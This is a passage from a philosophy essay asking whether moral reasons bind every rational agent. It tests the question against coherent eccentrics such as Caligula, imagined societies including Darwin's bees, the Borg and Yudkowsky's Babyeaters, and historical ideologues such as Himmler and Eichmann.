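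Street uses Caligula to argue that what matters depends on the values each agent starts with. Selim Berker's seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), explains the theory behind her argument with an example. Suppose I judge that I have conclusive reason to get to Rome, and that flying is the only way. Street thinks that I cannot, in full awareness, also judge that I have no reason at all to board a plane. If I did, I wouldn't really value getting to Rome. So an agent's values commit it to further judgments without any outside standard. Street holds that something is a reason for an agent if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's own values.

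Her argument about Caligula can be put like this:

1. There could be an agent who knows all the relevant non-moral facts, is perfectly consistent, and basically values only the suffering of others.
2. A fact is a reason for an agent only if the judgment that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that agent's own values.
3. The judgment "their suffering is a reason for me to stop" does not survive scrutiny from the standpoint of Caligula's values.
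4. So the suffering of others gives Caligula no reason to stop.
5. The same suffering does give a reason to someone whose values include concern for others.
6. So whether suffering counts against an act, for a given agent, depends on values that could have been different.

If this argument is sound, the binding claim is false. Caligula and a kind person could face the same fact in the same circumstances, and that fact would be a reason for only one of them.

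Some people accept step 2 but reject step 3. Street counts Korsgaard among them, reading her as claiming that moral principles survive scrutiny from every agent's standpoint. Berker doubts that Korsgaard means this. The Caligula example, however, is meant to make step 3 plausible. Caligula values suffering, so he is committed to finding efficient ways to cause it, but it is hard to see where he would acquire a commitment to mercy.

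A realist will reject step 2 because realists don't think coherence is enough to make someone right. A detective can have a perfectly coherent theory and still accuse the wrong person. Likewise, Caligula can have coherent values and still be wrong about what other people's suffering gives him reason to do.

Berker uses an example to show that step 2 needs defending. Suppose I judge that my brother has conclusive reason to get to Rome, and flying is the only way to get there. From my point of view, he has a reason to fly. It doesn't follow that he really has one, since I might be wrong about his need to go. Street thinks that it does follow when the judgment is about my own reasons. She may be right, but this is a claim about what gives people reasons, and she had said that she was only analysing what it is to value something. Without claiming that step 2 is false, Berker argues that Street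 has to rely on a normative intuition to reach it, just as realists rely on intuitions when they say that agony counts against the pump.

The same thing happens when an agent's values conflict. Berker imagines Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also conclusive reason to live a long life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street says that the value that is more deeply hers takes priority, and that this depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other values. This seems sensible for Beth. But suppose that a less single-minded emperor loves cruelty more than anything and also feels some weak, peripheral pity. On Street's view, his pity should give way because it is weak, whereas a realist could say that the pity is the only thing he gets right.

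Many people reject Street's conclusion because it seems to let Caligula off. The summary of her paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), gives some of her replies. Caligula's reasons to torture children give us no reason to join in. We can condemn him, and we would be within our rights to stop him. These replies remove most of the practical worry, since we don't need Caligula's agreement to stop him. But they don't remove the thought that he is *wrong* to torture children in a sense that goes beyond our opposition to him. Street's defender will say that the realist now has to explain what this extra wrongness is and how anyone could know about it. That is a fair demand, but the Caligula case doesn't show that the realist can't meet it.

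### Is arbitrariness a mistake?

One might hope to criticise eccentrics without relying on any view about which aims are good. In an earlier post, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), Chappell says the Tuesday man's preference is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike. He thinks a more coherent set of desires would treat pleasure on a future Tuesday like pleasure on any other day. If arbitrariness is a kind of incoherence, even thin rationality might rule out some strange aims.

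In an online exchange, a critic of Chappell's view tested this idea with another eccentric, an agent that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers, except for the 137th, on the Moon in digits a mile high. (Each Fibonacci number, after the first two, is the sum of the two before it.) Someone tells the agent that the omission is arbitrary and that it should make its desires more consistent. The agent ignores this, because listening won't help it write the numbers it wants. The critic asked what "rational" could mean here if not that the agent chooses well given its goals.

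Chappell answered that he meant the ordinary sense of the word, which he thinks nobody can define. Calling a decision irrational criticises it, much like calling it crazy or foolish, whereas saying that it maximises expected utility only describes it. He seems right that these are different ideas and that people use both, but that doesn't settle whether skipping the 137th number deserves the criticism.

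The agent wants the sequence with a gap, and it gets that. It would have failed by its own standards if it had wanted the whole sequence and left a number out. A potter might leave one tile in a wall unglazed because she likes it that way, and few people would call her irrational. Parfit himself quotes Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the Moon, and calls it an excellent whim. It is hard to see why wanting a thousand numbers on the Moon with one missing should be a worse one.

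The Tuesday man is easier to criticise, because he cares about pain on the other six days. If asked why he wants an anaesthetic for an operation on Wednesday, he would presumably say that the operation will hurt. Tuesday's operation will hurt more, so his own answer seems to apply to it too. The agent on the Moon may never have given a reason for wanting the other 999 numbers, in which case we have no stated reason that we could apply to the 137th.

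But even the Tuesday man can reply that he minds only pain on days other than Tuesday, so the cases are not alike. We find this absurd because we think that how pain feels matters and its date does not. The principle of treating like cases alike therefore helps only when we already know which similarities matter. Adams (1989) raises this sort of difficulty in discussing *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to, say, the smell of eucalyptus, and he offers no argument for the difference. He thinks it is obvious, which Adams says takes us back to intuition.

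Removing arbitrariness does not always lead towards morality, either. Imagine a Caligula who tortures only people who live within a mile of his palace. His neighbours complain that the boundary is arbitrary. He thinks it over, agrees, and begins torturing people in the next province as well. His aims are now more uniform, and many more people suffer. The Tuesday man could likewise become more consistent by ceasing to care about his pain on Wednesdays too.

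### What a description can prove

Describing a coherent eccentric doesn't show that one could exist. Readers may follow a novel about a mathematician who discovers the largest prime number, even though there is no largest prime. The description of Caligula might also contain an unnoticed contradiction. Gularte thinks that nobody could fully understand another's suffering and delight in it. Still, anyone who claims that thin rationality rules Caligula out should be able to identify the contradiction, and the arguments from agency did not reveal one.

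Caligula's aim might also fail to survive reflection. A real tyrant who read his victims' letters and pictured their last hours might begin to pity them, and Williams counts such vivid imagining as part of deliberation. If Caligula has to avoid the letters to keep his aim, he is not as well informed as the story says. But we can stipulate that he reads them eagerly and enjoys his cruelty more, and nothing we know about human tyrants proves that every possible mind would respond with pity. The stipulation is riskier when the eccentric is otherwise like us, because human desires depend on one another and it is hard to change only one. We also tend to picture ourselves in the eccentric's place, so some people's certainty about the Tuesday man may come from imagining their own pain when Tuesday arrives.

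The two sides would read the case differently even if every detail were settled. Followers of Hume conclude that Caligula makes no error at all because he makes no error of fact or logic. Realists agree that he makes no error of that kind, but they think he is so clearly wrong that there must be other kinds. The two sides disagree about whether there is anything else to be wrong about, and the story does not settle that. A small part of the dispute is verbal. Parfit uses "irrational" to mean only "open to rational criticism", which comes in degrees, and he says it would hardly matter if Hume's followers refused to use the word but agreed that some desires give no good reason to act. Street would not agree that Caligula's desires give him no good reason to act.

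So coherent eccentrics are a serious problem for anyone who says that consistency alone leads every agent to morality, but not for Parfit or Scanlon, who don't think reasons depend on the agent's own standpoint.

Caligula also looks like a counterexample to the motive claim, since he understands suffering and isn't moved to stop causing it. But his case can't easily refute both claims at once. If Street is right, his victims' agony gives him no reason to stop, so he isn't ignoring any reason he has. If the realist is right, it does give him a reason, and he may see this and carry on. His case would then show that a thinly rational agent can understand a moral reason and be unmoved by it, though a defender of the motive claim could still say that he is irrational in the thick sense.

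We learn much less from Caligula about whether every rational agent *could* understand moral reasons, because the story stipulates what he understands and is vague about what that is. He may know exactly how a burn feels, how long it will hurt and how strongly his subjects will condemn him for inflicting it, yet sincerely believe that none of this counts against what he is doing. In that case he can predict the effects of his cruelty very well, but it would be a mistake to cite him as someone who sees why cruelty is wrong and doesn't care.

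## Imagined societies: hives, collectives and other species

A reader can always suspect that a lone eccentric like Caligula is damaged in some way the story leaves out. A society with a strange aim is harder to dismiss as damaged, because its members teach the aim to their children, argue about how to pursue it and feel guilty when they fall short.

### Darwin's bees

Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours, though not necessarily the same conscience as ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. (Worker bees do kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill daughters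 that are rival queens.) Darwin thought that social instincts are always present, while an impulse like hunger soon passes and leaves only a faint memory. A bee who spared her brother on a whim would later feel the enduring instinct unsatisfied and judge that she ought to have killed him.

The philosopher Frances Power Cobbe objected to Darwin's argument in "Darwinism in Morals" (1871), reprinted in Stone's *Frances Power Cobbe*. She accepted that our particular duties depend on circumstances. She compared ethics to geometry, which can prove that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but cannot tell a farmer whether his field is such a triangle. Benevolence likewise tells us to relieve want, but we learn from experience what a particular person needs. In a world where nobody needed food, there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there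 could be no murder. But she thought that no principle of benevolence, however far it was stretched, could justify worker bees killing drones. She concluded that Darwin must mean that the principles themselves could have been reversed. On that view, conscience would be like a compass with no pole to point to, and right and wrong would not exist outside our own minds. She told Darwin that his doctrine, if generally accepted, would mean the end of human virtue, and she still thought so in 1883.

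Darwin thought Cobbe had misread the example. In a letter to the journalist John Morley (14 April 1871), he wrote that among the bees the principle of acting for the good of all members of the community "would still have held sovereign sway". Emma Darwin passed the same reply on to Cobbe in a letter probably written the same day. Henry Sidgwick also defended Darwin. As Stone explains, Sidgwick took Darwin to mean only that different acts promote the general happiness in different circumstances.

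These two defences rely on different principles. The general happiness includes the drones' happiness. But in the same letter to Morley, Darwin said he would have laughed to scorn the idea that the greatest happiness is the foundation of morals. His own principle was the good of the community, and a hive can flourish even if every drone dies miserably. He did write "all the members", which ought to include the drones, but it is hard to see how being killed is good for them.

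### Which principle do the bees follow?

Suppose the bees can talk, and a visitor arrives in autumn as the workers are driving the drones out to die. The workers explain that there isn't enough honey to feed everyone until spring. So far they sound like people in an overloaded lifeboat, who may care about everyone aboard and still think that some must go over the side.

The visitor could learn more by coming back after an unusually good summer. If the workers now let the drones stay, and are glad to, they probably value their brothers' lives much as we value ours, and killed them only because food was scarce. If they go on killing when the stores are full, scarcity was not the reason. The visitor could also offer to feed the drones elsewhere. Sidgwick was confident that "a superior bee" would aspire to a milder solution. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had responded to similar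 pressures by killing infant girls. The visitor could also find out whether the workers prefer a quick death for the drones to a slow one, and what they say to a worker who hesitates. "I know, but we have no choice" would suggest that they kill reluctantly, as people in a lifeboat might, while "What is there to hesitate about?" would suggest that they give a drone's life no weight.

In an intermediate case, the workers might spare the drones only if they lost no honey by doing so. They would then give the drones' lives some weight, but far less than a human would.

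Cobbe argued that bees like this could not arise, because usefulness alone does not turn into conscience. She claimed that peoples who had long killed infants or the elderly because it was useful had never come to see the killing as a sacred duty. Her evidence was second-hand, and she set aside practices that people believed God had commanded, which are the most likely cases of people killing from a sense of duty.

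Moral reasons could still bind every intelligent being even if the bees give the drones' lives no weight. Priest reads the passage as saying that species would have different moral codes because their physical and social environments differ. That is a claim about what bees would believe, and they could be wrong about whether a drone's death counts against killing him. Cobbe moved too quickly from the thought that conscience might have approved of different acts to the conclusion that there would be no moral truths for it to recognize.

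Cobbe made a better objection by comparing two accidents at sea. In one, a man tries to save his friend and accidentally causes his death. In the other, he deliberately withholds help out of jealousy. The first man feels regret, however deep, but the second feels remorse. Darwin attributed such feelings to an unsatisfied instinct, but Cobbe thought this could explain at most the regret. If she was right, a bee who spared her brother might feel uneasy without feeling guilty, and it would be unclear whether the bee's "ought" was a moral word.

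### Lions, Andromedans and the origin of our values

Michael Ruse (1985) asks a similar question in the title of *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?*, with the same ambiguity. If Andromedans reproduce by releasing eggs and sperm into the sea, nothing they do could be rape, and a rule against it would be as useless to them as a rule against murder would be to immortals. The hard case is a species whose members are forced into sex and suffer for it as humans do, while everyone around them sees nothing wrong.

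Ruse, in *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics*, concludes that Darwinism points to "an essential relativism about morality". In a line he later quoted, he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson had also written that ethics is an illusion natural selection gave us to make us cooperate. These conclusions differ because relativism allows that killing drones may really be right for bees, whereas if ethics is an illusion, neither killing nor sparing them is right for anyone. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson object to treating ethical premises like mathematical propositions that hold independently of human evolution, which is how Cobbe treated them.

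Sharon Street turned cases like these into an argument against realism in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). She imagines that we had evolved more like lions. Males would often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them. Had we evolved more like social insects, we might feel overwhelmingly drawn to serve the community and care little about our own survival. Her argument then runs roughly as follows:

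1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which things humans tend to value.
2. Realists think that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are. They have to say how selection is related to these truths.
3. If there is no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if selection had pushed us towards the truth.
4. If selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truth, this is a scientific claim, and a poor one. Creatures who care for their young leave more descendants, and that explains why the tendency spread without mentioning whether it is correct.
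5. So either our values are probably far off the mark, or what is valuable depends on our attitudes after all.

The fourth step is persuasive because moral belief is so different from eyesight. A lion who saw antelopes that weren't there would go hungry, so selection favours lions who are right about antelopes. A lion who was wrong about the morality of killing cubs would suffer no such disadvantage.

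A realist can reply that evolution gave us starting points but we can reason beyond them. Humans probably evolved to favour their own group, yet many people now think that a stranger's pain counts as much as a neighbour's. Intelligent lions might hold a similar debate about cubs. Street answers that whenever we criticise one value we rely on others, and selection shaped those too. That seems right, but selection does not obviously favour the conclusion that strangers matter equally, so a realist will want to know where that conclusion came from.

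If Street's argument succeeds, it makes it hard for realists to explain how we could know that lions would have a reason to spare the cubs. It does not directly show that they would have no such reason. The argument counts more directly against the grasp claim, because two equally intelligent species could each start from the values that helped their ancestors breed, and their intelligence would not guarantee that either species corrected those values.

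### The Borg

Darwin's bees kill within their own hive, while the Borg, a collective in *Star Trek*, absorb other species and claim to be doing them good. Their spokesman Locutus tells Worf, a starship officer, "We only wish to raise quality of life, for all species." Worf answers that he likes his species the way it is. According to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, the Borg regard freedom and self-determination as archaic, seem unable to understand why anyone resists, and don't want to inflict undue pain but don't hesitate to do so when necessary.

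Kavanagh, Kuhling and Keohane (2005), in *The Odyssey of Instrumental Rationality*, use the Borg to illustrate the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between skill in choosing means and judgment about which ends to pursue. They read the Borg as having taken this skill to an extreme and cut it off from judgment about ends. This is close to thin rationality, and it raises the question of what has gone wrong with the Borg's view of choice.

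The Borg have absorbed a great many people who prized their independence, and they keep those people's memories, which counts against the idea that they simply fail to notice that choice is valuable. Their queen hopes to use a former drone, Seven of Nine, to understand individuality better and so make humans easier to absorb. The Borg therefore have, or can get, a good predictive grasp of individuals. On Gularte's view of understanding, a collective that could fully re-create a captive's terror would have to be against that terror. The Borg fit their drones with implants that suppress emotion, which may prevent the collective from re-creating it.

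Or perhaps they understand the value of choice but think a better life matters more. Parents reason like this when they take a screaming child to the dentist. If the Borg do too, one could argue with them about whether drones really live better. But the Borg refuse to absorb the Kazon, a species they consider unworthy because it would detract from their perfection. A collective that wanted to improve everyone's life would have no reason to leave out the people it thought worst off, so the Borg's talk of helping others seems a poor guide to what they want.

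Choice may have no point inside the Borg collective because the collective contains no separate persons. I don't need my left hand's permission to use it. If the Borg are one mind with many bodies, nobody inside is being overruled, and their society would follow the same principle in different circumstances. This may excuse how the Borg live, but it doesn't excuse what they do to others. Before the Borg took him and made him Locutus, Captain Jean-Luc Picard of the starship *Enterprise* was a separate person with plans of his own. The Borg also have plans, and they destroy ships that threaten them, so they know what it is like when others interfere with them.

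### One agent or many?

Danaher and Petersen's *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* distinguishes two ways a group can be unified. It has rational unity to the extent that its members share beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. It has phenomenological unity to the extent that they share experiences, so that they see, hear or feel the same thing. A well-run company has some rational unity, but when one employee burns her hand, the others don't feel the burn.

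They also distinguish hiveminds in a broad sense, where individuals form a further agent that matters morally, from hiveminds in a narrow sense, where the individuals have dissolved into the collective and nobody could recover them as separate beings. The Borg don't fully fit the narrow sense, because Picard and Seven of Nine both leave the collective and become individuals again. The Borg also need devices to suppress emerging individuality, which they wouldn't need if there were none to suppress. Drones may be more like people under permanent sedation than like cells in a body, in which case the collective is constantly overruling them.

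Danaher and Petersen imagine a collective mind that visits Earth and lets each person choose whether to merge with it. They think joining could be worthwhile, for four reasons. Merging would bring an intimacy that separate minds can't reach. It would make people better at solving problems that no individual fully understands. It would remove the partiality that comes from thinking of oneself as separate. It would also let people belong to something larger that might outlive them by centuries. Danaher and Petersen add that moral views on matters such as slavery and women's rights have changed dramatically, so we should be open to the possibility that our individualism is mistaken too.

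That last argument supports humility, but its examples fit Danaher and Petersen's case poorly. When people turned against slavery and the subjection of women, they mostly came to take *more* individuals seriously as individuals. The argument about partiality is also doubtful. They say that seeing everyone as part of a single hivemind would be a perfected form of impartial altruism. But a woman who bandages her own foot isn't being altruistic, and a fully merged collective that looks after its members is much the same. Its treatment of outsiders would be a better test of altruism. Danaher and Petersen suggest that many of the values we attach to individuals could pass to the collective as one large individual. If so, it would have neighbours it could treat well or badly.

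They say that people who are still separate should have to agree before they merge into a hivemind, though consent might stop mattering once the merger is complete. Complete merging would resemble a freely chosen death more than slavery, because nobody would be left to miss their freedom. They recommend trying a milder form of merging first. Tim Christie, whom they discuss, argued that a Borg-like society's morality would differ so much from ours that we can hardly imagine it. He may be right about the rules such a society would live by, but one principle could still cover both humans and hives if consent matters only where there are separate persons, and always matters there.

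### The Babyeaters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella "Three Worlds Collide" (2009) describes a society that is harder to explain in this way. A human ship meets the Babyeaters, intelligent aliens who produce far more young than they could raise and eat most of them after the young have become conscious and able to suffer. The practice began among ancestors who would have starved otherwise. Parents who tried to spare their own young were cheating everyone else, and eating one's own young became the model of unselfish conduct. The Babyeaters understand that humans object because the young suffer, but this does not move them.

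They also fail the test of the good summer, because they can cross interstellar space and scarcity can hardly explain why they continue the practice. Yet much of their morality is familiar. They admire sacrifice, despise cheats and think nobody should get special treatment for their own children. They disagree with humans mainly about how much a child's suffering counts against these values.

As with Caligula, the story leaves it unclear whether the Babyeaters are ignoring a reason they understand, but being unmoved by an objection is weak evidence of failing to understand it. Yudkowsky makes this point against his human characters with a third species, which is appalled that humans allow their own children to feel pain. The humans understand the objection but think they can answer it, for example by saying that pain is part of growing up, just as the Babyeaters think they can answer the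 humans' objection.

### When does "correct" mean "right"?

In an earlier parable, "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" (2008), Yudkowsky describes creatures who care above all about the size of heaps of pebbles. They think a heap of seven is correct and a heap of eight is not, and they have fought wars over disputed heaps. The reader soon sees that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, although the creatures have never put it that way. (The Pentars, whom researchers invented for a survey, have a similar enthusiasm for pentagons.)

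Yudkowsky thinks that the pebble-sorters are talking about something other than what is right, so they don't disagree with us about it. By "correct" they mean a property of heaps, and they are often right about which heaps have it. A human can agree that a heap of seven pebbles is correct and a heap of eight is not, without wanting to build either. On this view, the pebble-sorters have made no moral mistake, because they have no opinions about morality.

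Some facts about the creatures would help to decide whether their word "correct" means "right". Suppose a pebble-sorter learns what a prime number is, and someone asks whether prime heaps really are the correct ones. If it finds the question silly, "correct" may just be its word for "prime". If it worries about the question and looks for arguments, the word seems to mean something more like "what we ought to build". If the creatures also have separate words for discussing broken promises and injured children, and use them to blame and forgive one another, those words are better candidates for translation as "right" and "wrong".

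Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised the same problem in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who had imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid people there call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ. When a visitor from Earth says "water is H2O" and a local says "water is XYZ", they don't disagree, because each is talking about the liquid on their own planet.

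Some moral realists had argued that "right" refers to whatever property causally guides our use of the word, just as "water" refers to the stuff that guides our use of "water". Horgan and Timmons suppose that the property guiding people on Earth has to do with good consequences. On Moral Twin Earth, where people are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy, the property has to do with duties that hold whatever the consequences. People on both planets use "right" to decide what to do and to judge each other. Suppose an Earthling says it is right to break a promise to save five people, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't. If the realists' theory is correct, they mean different things by "right" and don't actually disagree. Most readers think the two plainly do disagree, and Horgan and Timmons conclude that the theory is wrong.

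The intuition is strong, but the case is easy because the Twin Earthlings care about promises and injuries as we do and differ only over which matters more. The answer becomes less clear as their concerns become less like ours, and many readers no longer know what to say about beings who care only about pebbles. Janice Dowell has argued that our intuitions about how to translate languages nobody speaks are poor evidence in any case.

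Even if this is a real disagreement, it doesn't prove that there is a fact about who is right. Two people who both want the last seat on a train are in conflict without disagreeing about any fact, and a moral dispute between planets could be the same. Deciding that "correct" doesn't mean "right" wouldn't settle whether moral reasons bind the pebble-sorters either. If we taught a pebble-sorter our word, it could say, truly, that scattering a heap to free a trapped child would be right. It could still ask why it should do what is right when it could do what is correct, which is nearly the question the being at the pump asked about agony.

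### Could a whole society be wrong about everything?

Perhaps a sufficiently alien society is impossible, or at least impossible to recognise. Donald Davidson argued that we can interpret speakers only if we assume that most of what they believe is true. If a translation has the speakers saying that rain is dry and their mothers are younger than they are, we conclude that the translation is bad. Davidson extended this to values, arguing that we work out what people want partly by assuming that they want things it makes sense to want.

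Suppose a linguist hears the members of another species cheer whenever an adult strikes a child, and translates the cheer as "good". A few months later she learns that the young have to break out of a hard shell at a certain age and will suffocate if nobody cracks it. She had misunderstood why the adults strike the children, but her translation of the cheer was probably about right. If she found nothing of value in anything they said, it would be more reasonable to doubt her translations than to conclude that the species was thoroughly evil.

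This is good advice for translators, but it doesn't rule out much. Davidson's argument requires broad agreement, which leaves plenty of room for particular monstrous beliefs and practices. Yudkowsky's humans understand the Babyeaters because so much else about them makes sense, including their loyalty and their hatred of cheating. That understanding gives the humans better grounds for believing that the aliens really do eat their children. Even Koons's Martians, who have a concept no human can grasp, are recognisably horrified by the things it applies to.

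We can also often tell that a creature wants something without seeing any value in that thing. If the being at the pump repairs the cable every time it breaks and moves the pump when the seabed shifts, we can conclude that it wants the pump to run, even if we see no point in running it. Davidson's followers may say that we would still need to find the being sensible in other ways, such as wanting its repairs to work. But that requires only thin rationality, which a being can have while caring nothing about agony.

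### What the author decides

Kavanagh and colleagues argue that testing a theory on science fiction partly avoids a problem with studying the real world, where our own assumptions shape what we find. But invented societies seem worse in this respect, because they contain only what their writers put in. The Borg, for example, cannot understand resistance because scriptwriters wrote them that way. According to Memory Alpha, their creator first conceived them as insects, and they became cyborgs for budget reasons. Their stated aims also change between episodes, so the question of what they really value may have no answer.

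Stories are more useful for finding out what a claim commits someone to. Changing one detail at a time, such as the honey supply, whether the drones can recover, or whether the pebble-sorters have a word for broken promises, shows which facts a judgment depends on. The Babyeaters are a challenge to anyone who says that no rational society could treat eating children as a duty, much as Caligula is to similar claims about individuals. Whether Babyeaters could have evolved hardly matters here, since a claim about every possible rational being covers unlikely ones too, though it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what kinds of minds we might actually meet.

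A story can't show whether a real society would keep its aims after thinking about them. Yudkowsky can write that the Babyeaters hear the human objection and go on eating their children, but among millions of real Babyeaters, a few might begin to doubt the practice, and some of the children who survived might question it too.

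## Ideologues: historical cases and one from fiction

Philosophers use people who organised real atrocities as test cases because they were human, often intelligent and, in some cases, seemingly sincere. Their speeches, letters and trial testimony are evidence of their psychology, whereas a Babyeater's psychology has to be invented. An organiser of atrocities may count against the grasp claim if he could not see any reason to stop, or against the motive claim if he saw one and carried on.

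### Hare's fanatic

R. M. Hare wrote about a Nazi of this kind in *Freedom and Reason* (1963). He thought that a moral judgment is a prescription that the speaker must be willing to apply to everyone in the same situation. The profile *Richard Hare* explains that if it is wrong for me to break a promise to you, it is also wrong for you to break the same promise to me when our roles are reversed. Hare hoped this requirement would help people with different values to argue. A creditor who says he ought to send his debtor to prison has to consider whether his own creditor ought to send him there. If he can't accept that, he has to withdraw the judgment.

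Hare then tries the argument on a Nazi who says that Jews ought to die. He imagines showing the man documents that seem to prove that he and his wife are both the children of Jews. Most Nazis would presumably look for an exception. But this man could say, without contradicting himself, that he and his family should go to the camp too. Hare calls anyone who sincerely says this a fanatic. The fanatic puts his ideal, a world without Jews, above everyone's interests, including his own.

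Hare admits that logic and the facts cannot defeat the fanatic. Korsgaard's question, "how would you like it if someone did that to you?", doesn't work on him either. He would hate it, but he wouldn't think anyone was wronging him.

Hare's main reply is that there are very few fanatics. In his story, we then tell the Nazi that the documents are forgeries, and ask whether he still feels the same about killing Jews now that he has faced the possibility of being one. Hare thought that most Nazis had never seriously imagined this. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued further that someone who fully represents another person's suffering must come to want, just as strongly as that person does, not to suffer like that if he were in their place. The Nazi then has to weigh all these wants as if they were his own. His wish for a world without Jews would have to outweigh millions of people's wish to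 live, and Hare thought no real person's wish was that strong. If someone's wish were that strong, Hare's theory would imply that the fanatic was right, which many readers take as a reason to reject the theory. The fanatic can also reply that an ideal isn't just a very strong want to be weighed against others.

The forged documents may also prove less than Hare hoped. If the Nazi reads them and runs for the border, he may have given up his principle, or he may still think he ought to die but lack the courage, like a robber who believes in long prison sentences and flees from the police. Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan organiser who had belonged to the American Nazi Party, shot himself in 1965 on the day The New York Times revealed that he was Jewish. He may not be a real example of Hare's fanatic, because he had known about his family all along and may have killed himself out of shame or fear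 of his comrades.

### Himmler and Huckleberry Finn

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, complained about Germans whose principles gave way when applied to someone they knew. On 4 October 1943, he told senior SS officers in Posen (now Poznań) that every party member talks easily about exterminating the Jews, but then each of 80 million Germans has one decent Jew he wants to spare. Yad Vashem's *From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan* reproduces the passage. Himmler said that most of his listeners knew what it was like to see a hundred corpses lying together, or a thousand, and that enduring this and having "stayed decent" had made them hard. He claimed that they had "the moral right" and a duty to their people to destroy a people that wanted to destroy them. But he said that they had no right to take even a watch or a cigarette for themselves, and that SS men who had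 stolen from the dead would die for it.

In this passage, Himmler claims a right to kill and denies that his men had a right to steal, which is how someone with a moral code talks, however terrible the code. *Himmler's Posen speech*, a commentary on the passage, says instead that the Nazis saw no right or wrong in the struggle between races, because they thought the strong simply killed the weak. That reading fits some of what Hitler said but fits this passage badly.

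Jonathan Bennett (1974) reads Himmler this way in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, and compares him with Huck, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him for helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says he is white. He thinks he has done wrong because he was too weak to turn Jim in.

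Bennett notes that every reason Huck can think of is a reason to turn Jim in, and that Huck has only a feeling on the other side. Bennett thinks Himmler followed principle over feeling. He takes Himmler's word "decent" to mean that Himmler wanted his men to keep their human sympathies while acting against them. Himmler also boasted that the SS had neither become heartless ruffians nor gone soft and had breakdowns. According to his physician, Felix Kersten, Himmler admitted that the killing would cause the Jews much suffering and would be a great burden for him. Kersten attributed Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions to a division in his mind.

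If Bennett is right, a man can feel for his victims, know roughly what he is doing to them, and still be certain that he ought to do it. Sympathy would then not be enough for moral understanding, though it might still be necessary.

But there is little evidence that Himmler felt much for the people he killed. In another part of the same speech, translated in *Excerpt from Himmler’s Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen (October 4, 1943)* (German History in Documents and Images), he tells the SS to be honest, decent and loyal to members of their own blood "and to nobody else". Staying decent may have meant little more than not stealing and not breaking down. *The Exterminationist Mindset*, by the historian Jason Dawsey for the National WWII Museum, observes that Himmler shows no sympathy for the murdered and a great deal for the men who had to murder them. Even in Kersten's report, the burden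 is Himmler's own, and historians don't regard Kersten as a very reliable witness. Himmler clearly knew that his victims suffered, but knowing this requires only perspective-taking.

Bennett's third example, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, seems to have felt no conflict. Edwards argued that an offence against an infinitely good God deserves infinite punishment, and that the saints in heaven will rejoice when they see the damned in torment. Bennett thinks Edwards's morality was worse than Himmler's, although Edwards hurt nobody by it. His reasoning is orderly, and pity never seems to have made him recheck it.

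On the raft, Huck seems to understand through sympathy something that his principles miss. Bennett doesn't quite say this, because he thinks sympathy is a feeling, not a judgment about what one ought to do. On his reading, Huck does the right thing without seeing that it is right. Nomy Arpaly disagrees in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person over the course of the journey, and that he responds to this even though he could never state it as a reason. If so, Huck understands something about value that his own theory of morality contradicts.

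Arpaly's reading is attractive, but whatever Huck has grasped about Jim doesn't seem to extend far beyond him. Later in the novel, Huck invents a steamboat explosion to explain why he is late. When a woman asks whether anybody was hurt, he says no, and adds that the explosion killed a slave. He is playing a part, so this is weak evidence, but he also never thinks to condemn slavery in general. That would take the kind of abstract thinking that Bennett says Huck can't or won't do. Someone who felt nothing for Jim might have condemned it after asking whether one person can own another.

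Sympathy can also mislead. Bennett's example is a mother who won't hand her sick, terrified child to the doctor. He thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies without letting sympathy win every time. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, but after seeing men die of gas he became nearly a pacifist and could no longer believe that it was sweet and fitting to die for one's country. An alien without sympathy would have one fewer way to discover that its principles were as bad as Himmler's.

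### Eichmann and the categorical imperative

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, told the Israeli police that he had tried all his life to live by Kant's categorical imperative. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, Judge Yitzhak Raveh asked what he meant. Peped's *Eichmann’s trial invokes Kant* (2010) reproduces the exchange. Eichmann answered that the principle of his will must be such that it could become the principle of a universal law. Asked whether deporting Jews had conformed to this, he said, "No, certainly not", explaining that he had been acting under compulsion and that a man who isn't his own master can't choose his principles. He then said that the imperative also included obedience to the authorities. Raveh told him that his answers were inconsistent. Eichmann added that he had read the *Critique of Practical Reason* during the deportations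 and had realised he could not live entirely by Kant's principle at the time, although he would have liked to.

If this testimony were honest, Eichmann would be a possible counterexample to the motive claim, because he would have continued the deportations despite seeing that they were wrong. But he was on trial for his life, and any educated defendant could have predicted what the judges wanted to hear about killing.

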